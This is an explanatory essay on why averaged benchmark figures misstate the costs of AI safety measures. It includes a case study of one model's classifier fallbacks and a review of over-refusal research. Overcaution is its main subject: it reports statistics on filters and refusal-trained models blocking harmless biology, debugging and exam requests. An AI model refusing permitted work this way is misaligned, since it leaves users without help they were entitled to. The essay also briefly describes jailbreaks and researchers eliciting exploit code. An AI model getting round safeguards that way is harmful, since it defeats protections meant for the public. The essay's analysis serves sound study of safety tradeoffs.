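# Why averaged benchmark tradeoffs mislead deployment decisions about AI safety measures

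## How the cost of a safety measure is averaged

A safety measure is anything a company adds to an AI system, in most cases a large language model, to reduce harm. Safety measures also make the system less useful for legitimate purposes. Developers tend to express that loss as one average, such as 0.05% of requests refused or two points lost on a benchmark (a fixed set of scored test questions). The average can be accurate for the requests it was measured on and still be far too high or far too low for a particular product, because people use different products for different things.

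Four kinds of safety measure are common. In refusal training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A monitor follows an agent's actions during a task and raises an alarm or halts the task when an action looks dangerous. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach.

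### Who pays for what

A safety measure can burden three parties: the provider who trains and serves the model, the developer who builds a product on it, and the end user. When a filter blocks a harmless request, or the model declines one because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal), the user gets no answer and the developer may lose a customer. The measure can also make answers slower, or worse in ways the user often doesn't notice. Whoever runs the measure pays for the computing, so the provider pays for a filter on its own servers and the developer pays for a sandbox around its own agents. A failed agent task wastes whatever the developer had already spent on it. Staff at either company also spend time reading alarms and answering complaints.

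The party that chooses a safety measure may bear little of the resulting loss in performance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. The main training run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That was a small expense for OpenAI, but it doesn't show which customers' tasks the new model handled worse.

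### "Alignment tax" and "safety tax"

The usual name for the whole cost of a safety measure is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. The LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment Tax* also calls it a "safety tax" and counts developer time and extra computing as well as lost performance.

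Experimental papers on safety measures have mostly focused on lost performance, which they measure on benchmarks. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a very light measure in which they placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each question. On Python coding problems, the smaller models did clearly worse with the added text, while the two largest did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse. The measure's effect on performance therefore depended on the model and the task.

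Ouyang and colleagues found losses on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. They removed much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. They also compared such tests with the prompts OpenAI's customers typed. Classification and question answering, which suit automatic scoring, made up about 18% of those prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The prompts came from a web page for trying out the models, so they were not a record of finished products in use. Later work kept to the same kind of public test. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured the tax from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on question answering, reading comprehension and translation from French.

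*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of refusal training on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. After training on 1,000 examples from a set called SafeChain, the model gave harmful answers to 30.8% of a set of harmful questions, down from 60.4%, and its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell by 7.09 points. Accuracy fell by 10 points on AIME24 (competition mathematics), 7.07 on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 4.2 on MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). With another training set, made of short, direct refusals, harmful answers fell to 0.8% and the average loss rose to 30.9 points. MATH500, the least affected test under SafeChain, now had the largest loss, 42.8 points, which shows that the test most affected by one safety measure may not be the most affected by another.

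The figure of 7.09 also depends on how the tests are weighted. Huang and colleagues gave each test a third of the weight, though AIME24 has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500. The 10 points lost on AIME24 amount to three problems. If every question counted equally, the same answers would give an average loss of about 5.2 points. Both averages are valid, but there is no particular reason to expect either to reflect the questions a given company's customers ask.

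*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) narrows the term "safety tax" to the drop in a model's reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training, and sets it to zero if there is no drop. When performance is averaged across subjects, a gain in algebra can offset a loss in chemistry, and a company that makes chemistry software would then see a tax of zero even though the model had become worse at chemistry.

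### The average and its error

Divide the legitimate requests to a product into strata, groups whose members bear roughly the same cost, such as health questions or security debugging. Let wₖ be the share of all requests that fall into stratum k, and cₖ the cost there, for instance the percentage of requests that the measure wrongly blocks. The average cost is

C(w) = Σ wₖ cₖ

where the sum runs over all strata. A benchmark has shares of its own, vₖ, which its makers fixed when they chose the questions. A developer who takes the benchmark's average as a forecast for the product makes an error of

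C(w) − C(v) = Σ (wₖ − vₖ) cₖ.

The error is zero if the two sets of shares match or if the cost is the same in every stratum. In the second case, the differences between the shares cancel because each set adds up to one. Errors from different strata can also cancel by chance, but that isn't a reliable basis for planning. Otherwise, the error is at most the gap between the highest and lowest stratum costs, multiplied by the fraction of requests that would have to change stratum to turn one mix into the other. The error can therefore be large only if costs vary widely between strata and the two mixes differ greatly.

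Suppose a safety measure causes 10% of legitimate requests on one subject to fail and has no effect on other subjects. If half of a benchmark's questions are on that subject, the average failure rate on the benchmark is 5%. With the same model and measure, the rate would be 0.2% for a general assistant that gets 2% of its requests on the subject, and 9% for a specialist firm that gets 90%. The benchmark average is 25 times too high for the assistant, whose developer might reject a measure that has almost no effect on its users, and little more than half the actual rate for the firm.

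A developer who knows its own shares can use them in the formula in place of the benchmark's. This assumes that the measure's cost in each stratum is the same in the product as in the benchmark. Often it isn't, because health questions from nurses differ from those a test author made up. If the cost in stratum k is dₖ in the product, an error of Σ wₖ (dₖ − cₖ) remains after the shares are corrected.

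### Three faults

Wrong weights are the fault in the example above. The average describes a mix of requests that the product does not have.

An average can also use the wrong unit. The usual figure is a false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests or actions that a measure wrongly flags. But a customer may be paying for a session that ends in a usable answer, or for a run, which is one complete agent task with perhaps hundreds of model calls. If a single false alarm halts a run, a false positive rate that is negligible per call can still halt a serious share of runs. Counting by user gives another figure, since heavy users encounter the measure far more often than occasional ones.

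The last fault is that a mean can hide large losses for a minority of users, even when the weights and the unit are correct. The general assistant's average loss of 0.2% is accurate, but if the requests on the affected subject all come from the same 2% of users, who ask about little else, those users lose one request in ten while the other 98% lose nothing. Benchmarks also give the least reliable figures for small groups. If a measure wrongly blocks 5% of a group's requests and the benchmark contains 30 requests from that group, there is about a one in five chance that none of them is blocked and the group's measured loss is zero.

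### The same dispute over computer speed

In the 1980s, computer engineers argued about how to combine a machine's speeds on several test programs into one number. A common method was to divide each result by that of a reference machine and take the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, showed that this leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results.

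Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected. The geometric mean does give the same ranking whichever machine serves as the reference, but in Smith's view it is "consistently wrong", because what matters to the owner of a computer is the total time it needs for the work. Smith made the point with an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, in which program 1 makes up 60% of the workload and program 2 the other 40%. Both means use those shares as weights, and all entries are times:

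| Processor | Time for program 1 | Time for program 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest of the three by the arithmetic mean of the times and the fastest by the geometric mean. Smith was right to trust the arithmetic mean, since only it is proportional to the hours the machine will be busy. But that ranking holds only for this workload. For an owner whose work is 90% program 1, the arithmetic means become 22, 17 and 38, and Y is the fastest.

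Another of Smith's examples shows how averaging in the wrong unit can mislead. One computer finishes two equally large programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, while another takes 20 seconds for each. The first takes 25 times as long overall. But if one converts the times into speeds, in millions of operations per second, and averages those, the first appears ten times faster (50.1 against 5.0), because its very high speed on one program dominates the average. Smith also noticed that anyone told a computer takes "10 seconds" would ask for which program, but people don't ask this when given a rate. A refusal rate has the same defect as a speed, because it seems complete without the list of requests used to measure it.

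Smith accepted that one weighted figure can predict performance very accurately when people clearly understand the workload, including which programs run and how often. Computer engineers could add up running times because every program's time is measured in seconds. But a blocked request, a slower reply and an hour of an engineer's time have no common unit until somebody puts a price on each, and a hospital and a games company would set different prices.

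### From a benchmark score to a deployed system

Several papers from 2026 discuss the same gap for AI, mostly focusing on harm rather than cost. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, argues that for a system in use, one should ask which claim a measurement supports and under what conditions before asking how high the score is.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the software and instructions around it, and the context of use, including who the users are. They give the example of two clinical advice tools built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history,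 current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two tools. In an experiment with 180 transcripts from three leading models, they also found that one set of instructions, meant to help users check the answers, raised one model to the top score and left another's score unchanged. If a model's surroundings can change its behaviour that much, they can presumably also change the cost of a safety measure within a stratum, and reweighting the strata does not correct that part of the error.

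The weights also affect estimates of harm. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of tests passed or failed, and that 68% test only single exchanges. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

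Benchmarks are still useful. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts will miss the problem entirely less than 5% of the time. A modest-sized test is therefore informative about common events, and the same calculation applies to wrongly blocked requests. But Kaur adds that the test prompts must represent those the system will receive in use.

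*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) shows that a benchmark settles a decision only if all cases with the same benchmark result call for the same action. Its data come from toxicology, materials science and image recognition, so we can learn little about chatbots from its percentages, but the same logic applies. The benchmark gives both the general assistant and the specialist firm a cost of 5%. If each can tolerate a cost of 3%, the assistant's developer should adopt the measure and the firm should not. The paper also proves that no further statistic computed from the same evidence can settle such a case, so a confidence interval around the 5% would not help either developer, because they need to know what their own users ask.

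## Claude Fable 5's filters: one model, unequal costs

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with filters it had deliberately made too broad. The company published averages for how often the filters would intervene, and outside testers soon ran the model on their own task mixes. The filters changed almost nothing on some mixes and stopped nearly every task on others.

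### What happens to a flagged request

The filters are classifiers, AI models trained to recognise signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic said they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means querying a model on a large scale to train a competing model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

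The company also offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some of the filters off, to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. When a request falls back, the user therefore loses the difference in quality between the two models on that request. This loss is zero if both models would have answered correctly, but the user is left without a finished task if only the stronger model could have completed it. In the formula for the average cost, cₖ is the share of requests in stratum k that fall back, multiplied by the average drop in quality when they do.

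The drop also depends on how the request reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request automatically falls back to another model, whose answer may be slightly weaker. Developers who use the company's programming interface (API) get a reason for the refusal instead of an answer, unless they have switched fallback on or written code to retry with another model.

### The safety margin

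Many of the requests that the classifiers flag are harmless, as Anthropic knew they would be. It sets the classifiers to block dangerous requests and also a band of probably harmless ones, which it calls a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger for this model than for any earlier launch.

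This is partly because classifiers make mistakes, so a boundary drawn exactly at the edge of the harmful requests would let some of them through. A wide margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request. If the boundary is far from the dangerous material, such a jailbreak tends to let through only requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm anyway.

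Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how hard it is to separate good uses from bad ones in biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, began with toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can present their work as this kind of research. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. It believed that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

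For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a more detailed scheme with four classes of use. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own employer's systems to find weak points. Anthropic expected to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but still block a large fraction. Benign uses include debugging, log analysis and fixing known flaws, and the company accepts mistaken blocks there as part of the margin. A security analyst's daily work involves many requests close to what the classifiers should block, which a programmer who writes accounting software will rarely make.

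Anthropic openly chose to put most of the burden on a few professions so that everyone else could have the model sooner. Biologists who used its apps were no worse off than before the launch, since they could still get answers from Opus 4.8. But they got almost none of the improvement that the new model gave other customers.

### Under 5% of sessions, and most of biology

Anthropic stated in its launch announcement that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that Fable 5 would for now fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry.

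If almost every biology request fell back, and fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, then biology came up in at most about 5% of sessions. The low average mainly reflects how rarely Anthropic's customers ask about biology. We can learn almost nothing from it about how well the classifier tells dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. A company whose sessions are all about biology should have expected a fallback in nearly all of them.

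A session with fifty fallbacks also counts the same as a session with one. And the filters change the traffic that Anthropic counts. A biologist who gets three fallbacks in a morning may switch to another model for the afternoon, which lowers the share of sessions with a fallback even though the filter hasn't improved.

### Routine coding after the suspension

Fable 5 was initially available for three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after training a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more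 than 99% of cases.

The company warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also said the gain in security was modest, because several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities in its tests.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results before and after the suspension. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, Fable 5's score fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from "observability" tasks, in which the model has to find a fault from the logs and measurements of running software. Its score on these fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On "integration" tasks, which involve more building than diagnosis, it fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. On a separate test of agents doing professional-services work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

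The overall score is the plain average of the two software parts, so the 10-point loss applies to a team that splits its work evenly between them. With the same figures, a team that spends 90% of its time on diagnosis would lose 17.6 points, and one that spends 10% would lose 3.7. Debugging and log analysis are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so this loss falls on people the filter was not meant to stop.

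Mercor ran the two tests weeks apart and didn't publish how many tasks fell back, so something other than the classifier may have contributed. But the pattern fits Anthropic's earlier warning, and so does the result of a later test of similar work.

### The August change, product by product

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a version retrained on new data. The company had also rewritten its rules on which content is off limits, described harmless uses in more detail and asked experts for comments. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug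 development.

Anthropic expected total fallbacks to fall by 67% on Claude.ai (its chat service), 55% on Cowork (its agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code (its programming agent) and 7% on the API platform that outside developers build on. From these figures we can estimate b, biology's share of all fallbacks on a product before the change. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% and all others stayed the same, the total fell by 0.85 × b, so b is the total fall divided by 0.85.

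| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share of biology before | Left of every 100 fallbacks | Biology among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 33 | 12 |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 45 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 83 | 3 |
| API platform | 7% | 8% | 93 | 1 |

A change to one classifier removed two thirds of the interruptions for people who chat with the model but hardly reduced them for developers on the API. To predict either result from "85% fewer biology fallbacks," a reader would also need to know what each product's users ask.

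The implied shares assume an equal 85% cut everywhere, which is doubtful. Researchers' requests still fall back, and the API may well serve more research companies than the chat service does. If biology fallbacks on the API fell by only 35%, their share there would have been 20% instead of 8%. A later Anthropic announcement also described the 85% more narrowly, as the fall for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The cut in all biology fallbacks would then be smaller and the shares in the table too low. The shares can't be much too high, because even if the change had removed every biology fallback, biology's share would have equalled the total fall, which was 67% on Claude.ai and 7% on the API.

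These figures are all shares of fallbacks, so they don't measure how often fallbacks happen on a product. A product with few fallbacks could have any of the mixes in the table.

### Fable 5.1 and the users it helped less

Programmers had to wait for the next model, Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. It also claims 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same thing. Some of the reduction came from Anthropic allowing searches for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously restricted. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback.

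Of every 100 fallbacks on Claude Code before August, 83 remained after that month's biology change. If all the non-biology fallbacks concerned cybersecurity, 80 of those 83 were about cybersecurity, and September's 60% cut would bring them down to 32, for a total of 35. The August change would then account for 17 of the 65 avoided fallbacks and the September change for 48. On the chat service, the August change alone removed 67 of every 100.

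The 60% is also an average, and there is at least one large exception to it. The exception appears in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models on many kinds of professional task. Vals AI let Opus models take over whenever the filters intervened, then calculated a second score that counted every such task as failed. On SRE Bench (the initials usually stand for site reliability engineering, which means keeping online services running), 195 of 262 tasks needed an Opus model's help. The score was 22.90% with the help and 10.69% without it. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks with Opus help were passed (16%). The flagged tasks may simply have been harder, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. Still, about three quarters of these ordinary engineering tasks triggered a filter that Anthropic had just made more precise.

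Biologists remained the worst off. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at tasks from its benchmarks. On TxBench-PP, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks, and it refused every task that required long stretches of work. Requests about how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist antibiotics nearly always failed, as one would expect. The model also refused to interpret how people's genetic variants influence their response to drugs, which looks much less dangerous. Yet it never refused a task about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write code for statistical analysis.

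"Biology" is therefore too broad a category for planning. A zebrafish lab and an antibiotic resistance lab would both fall under it, but the same filter would affect their requests very differently.

LatchBio also found that refusal rates depended on the software used to run the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5 refused 49.3% of the time through an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time through Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often through Claude Code than through Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A developer who used a refusal rate from someone else's test could therefore be wrong by a factor of about three, even with the right model, the right tasks and corrected mix weights.

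The timing of the refusals makes them more disruptive. On the benchmarks outside biosecurity, most came after the model had started the analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) of output and four commands. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for single-cell data. LatchBio advises users to switch on a fallback model so they don't lose the work already done. Users can't fully predict such a refusal from the wording of their request. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and that any of it can trigger a fallback.

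### 0.03% of traffic

The Fable 5 safeguard with the smallest average effect in Anthropic's published figures drew the loudest protest. It was among the filters at launch, but the announcement didn't mention it. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the system card's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

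The second figure changes the meaning of the first. Suppose that 0.1% of organisations bear the whole effect, and that each sends r times as much traffic as the average organisation. Together they account for 0.1% × r of all traffic, so the affected part of their own traffic is

0.03% ÷ (0.1% × r) = 30% ÷ r.

The safeguard affects 30% of these organisations' requests if they send an average number, and 3% if they send ten times the average. Companies that build language models are probably heavy users, so the lower figure is more realistic. The share would be higher because "fewer than 0.1%" means the true number of organisations was smaller, but it could also be lower because "concentrated in" allows for some of the affected traffic to come from elsewhere. Either way, unless these customers sent more than ten times the average volume, they would have encountered the safeguard at least a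 hundred times as often as 0.03% suggests. The affected requests would also have been central to their business.

Customers couldn't have found out what share of their own traffic was affected, because nothing marked the weakened answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reports conversations with many of the author's friends who do AI safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. No count of affected traffic could have included this effect, because it occurred without any request being flagged.

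Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in the other areas. It explained, in a statement reproduced in a follow-up post by Willison (2026), that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it until they find a way around it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The visible version therefore probably flags more harmless requests than the original, and the 0.03% figure no longer applies. One reader of the post on silent safeguards soon triggered the visible fallback by asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader was satisfied with the answer from Opus 4.8 and would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

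### How benchmark makers scored the fallbacks

Companies that test new models had to decide how to score fallbacks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines ten benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions and counted its answers in Fable 5's score. Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9 points. Fallbacks occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure is lower, at under 5% of sessions, because ordinary use involves less science than the index does. The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

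A blended score makes the filters' effect look small, because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged questions and gets many of them right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 with these fallbacks beat Opus 4.8 by a little over 7 points. That lead must come entirely from the 91% of questions that Fable 5 answered itself, so its lead on those questions was about 7.7 points. If Fable 5 would have had the same lead on the other 9%, the fallbacks lowered its overall score by about 0.7 points, but a user who asks only questions of the flagged kind loses the full 7.7.

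Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the substitute for biology because it is less capable in biology, but this difference disappears in the index, which averages over so many other abilities. By September, the loss from a fallback looked even smaller than before. In newer results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 5 scored 63 on the index and the original Fable 5 scored 62, so the average user should lose nothing by being passed from Fable 5 to Opus 5.

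Vals AI also scored the original Fable 5 in two ways, as reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. On the Vals Index, a composite of tests of economically useful work, Fable 5 scored 75.14% if the answers from Opus 4.8 counted and 74.92% if each refusal counted as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same change in scoring lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The loss on GPQA Diamond was 37.62 points, about 170 times the 0.22-point loss on the Vals Index. At least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions must have triggered the filter, since the stricter method only removes answers that Opus 4.8 got right.

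The right score for a developer to use depends on the product's settings. The stricter score fits software that uses the API with fallback off, and the blended score fits Anthropic's apps. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that the fallback mainly affected four benchmarks: a coding test and three made up largely or partly of science questions. A law firm could therefore have ignored the choice between the two scores.

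Neither method shows how the model would have done without filters. Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come closer, since these are again one model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark in which agents write and run software, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though Opus models took over the flagged tasks. Opus 5 alone scored 52.3%, so the filters removed more than half of the new model's lead over this cheaper model.

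Some testers couldn't produce a normal result. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, about 35% of tasks triggered a refusal, and the switch to Opus 4.8 often came mid-task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those it shared with Opus 4.8. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic had begun storing all traffic with these models for 30 days to detect misuse, and the foundation would not share its secret questions under that policy.

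### A probe with exam questions

The clearest breakdown by subject comes from a small, anonymous experiment, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, one at a time through Claude Code. The prompt asked only for the letter of the right answer. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

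The blocked questions include one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals. The filters stopped all 15 questions in high-school biology and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The computer security result is surprising, given how much trouble the cybersecurity filter caused engineers. The author suggests that this filter may react to code and commands but ignore textbook knowledge.

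The 36% figure applies to a user who divides their time equally among the eight subjects, and probably few users do. The table shows the results reweighted for two hypothetical but more realistic users: a tutoring service for future medical students and one for economics students.

| Subject | Questions blocked | Share of the probe | Pre-medical tutoring | Economics tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
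| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 12.5% | 40% | 2% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 12.5% | 30% | 0% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 12.5% | 20% | 0% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 12.5% | 10% | 35% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 12.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 12.5% | 0% | 3% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected share blocked** | | **36%** | **69%** | **2%** |

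The pre-medical service would have lost 69% of its questions (40% × 100% + 30% × 60% + 20% × 53%), nearly twice the probe's average, and could hardly have used the model. The economics service would have lost 2% of its questions, all about biology.

Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample. A filter that blocks 18% of econometrics questions would still let 15 in a row through about one time in twenty. Even when mathematics, philosophy and econometrics are pooled, 45 questions without a block are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the economics service shouldn't have based its plans on the 2% figure. The author also emphasizes that the filters blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a split as uneven as 15 against 11 would still occur about one time in ten. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large for chance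 to explain.

The questions were not chosen at random, and students don't usually write to a tutor in exam format. Each block also returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The author warns that one such error can halt a whole session when several agents work together, so each block may have done more harm than it would in Anthropic's chat service.

These rates reflect the classifier's settings at launch, and Anthropic can retune it at any time without changing the model. The August change dealt with this sort of question. If it removed 85% of the blocks in every subject, the pre-medical service would now lose about 10% of its questions and the economics service 0.3%. Both would lose far fewer questions than before, but the share lost by the pre-medical service would still be 34 times that lost by the economics service.

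## Refusal training: cost by language and subject

Refusal training changes the model itself, unlike the filters on Fable 5, so it affects every product built on the model. What a user loses depends on how closely their language and work resemble the training examples.

### How a model learns to refuse harmless requests

Much of the wording in the harmful requests used for refusal training is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The model learns to associate ordinary phrases like "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing too, and the paper calls such cues refusal triggers.

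The researchers tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each cleaned request three times, moving further from the original each time, until the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office. A version of Llama 3 refused fewer than 4% of these requests before it was trained on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. Afterwards it refused 71% of both the cleaned requests and the closest rewrites, 64% of the next rewrites and 45% of the most distant.

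Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the same effect through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. If the model trains on refusing request x, its probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when adjusting the model to change its output for x also changes its output for x′. By this measure, the harmless question of how to cut jobs at one's company is close to the question of how to get rid of people one dislikes. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, in small samples of 25 each. K stayed fairly stable throughout training, so the training did not teach the model to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000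 refusals. Both models ended up refusing more than 90% of harmful requests and more than 20% of the look-alikes, and the two rates rose together.

Including helpful answers in refusal training limits how often models refuse harmless prompts. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models in Arabic on refusals alone, and within ten training steps three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts (*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*). With helpful answers mixed in, the best versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones.

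The subject of the helpful examples also matters. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 based on the refusal triggers. In the Llama 3 version, refusals on a set of harmless general conversation prompts fell from 57% to 21%, but the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8% on one test.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

Two benchmarks dominate research on over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, handwritten in ten categories, that look like harmful ones. A typical prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. OR-Bench has 80,000 software-generated prompts, and its subset OR-Bench-Hard contains those closest to the boundary with harmful requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *RefusalBench* that, among 32 models tested on OR-Bench, the safer ones tended to refuse more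 harmless prompts.

The makers of both benchmarks chose prompts that were likely to provoke a refusal. A score of 20% means that the model refuses a fifth of borderline prompts, which may be very rare in a given product. If p is the share of borderline prompts in a product's legitimate traffic, the formula for the average cost becomes

refusal rate = p × (rate on borderline prompts) + (1 − p) × (rate on ordinary prompts).

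After refusal training by reinforcement learning, Xue and colleagues' version of Llama 3 refused 98.5% of the borderline prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. If all other traffic were like GSM8K, a product using this model would refuse about 0.1% of requests when one in a thousand is borderline, and about 20% when one in five is. Estimating p, the share of borderline prompts, requires sampling the product's own traffic, which a later section covers.

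The refusal rate on ordinary prompts also needs checking, because it isn't automatically near zero. When the same model was trained on the same data with supervised fine-tuning instead, in which the model imitates example answers, it refused 96% of GSM8K problems. This was a small research model after fairly crude training, and no company would release it.

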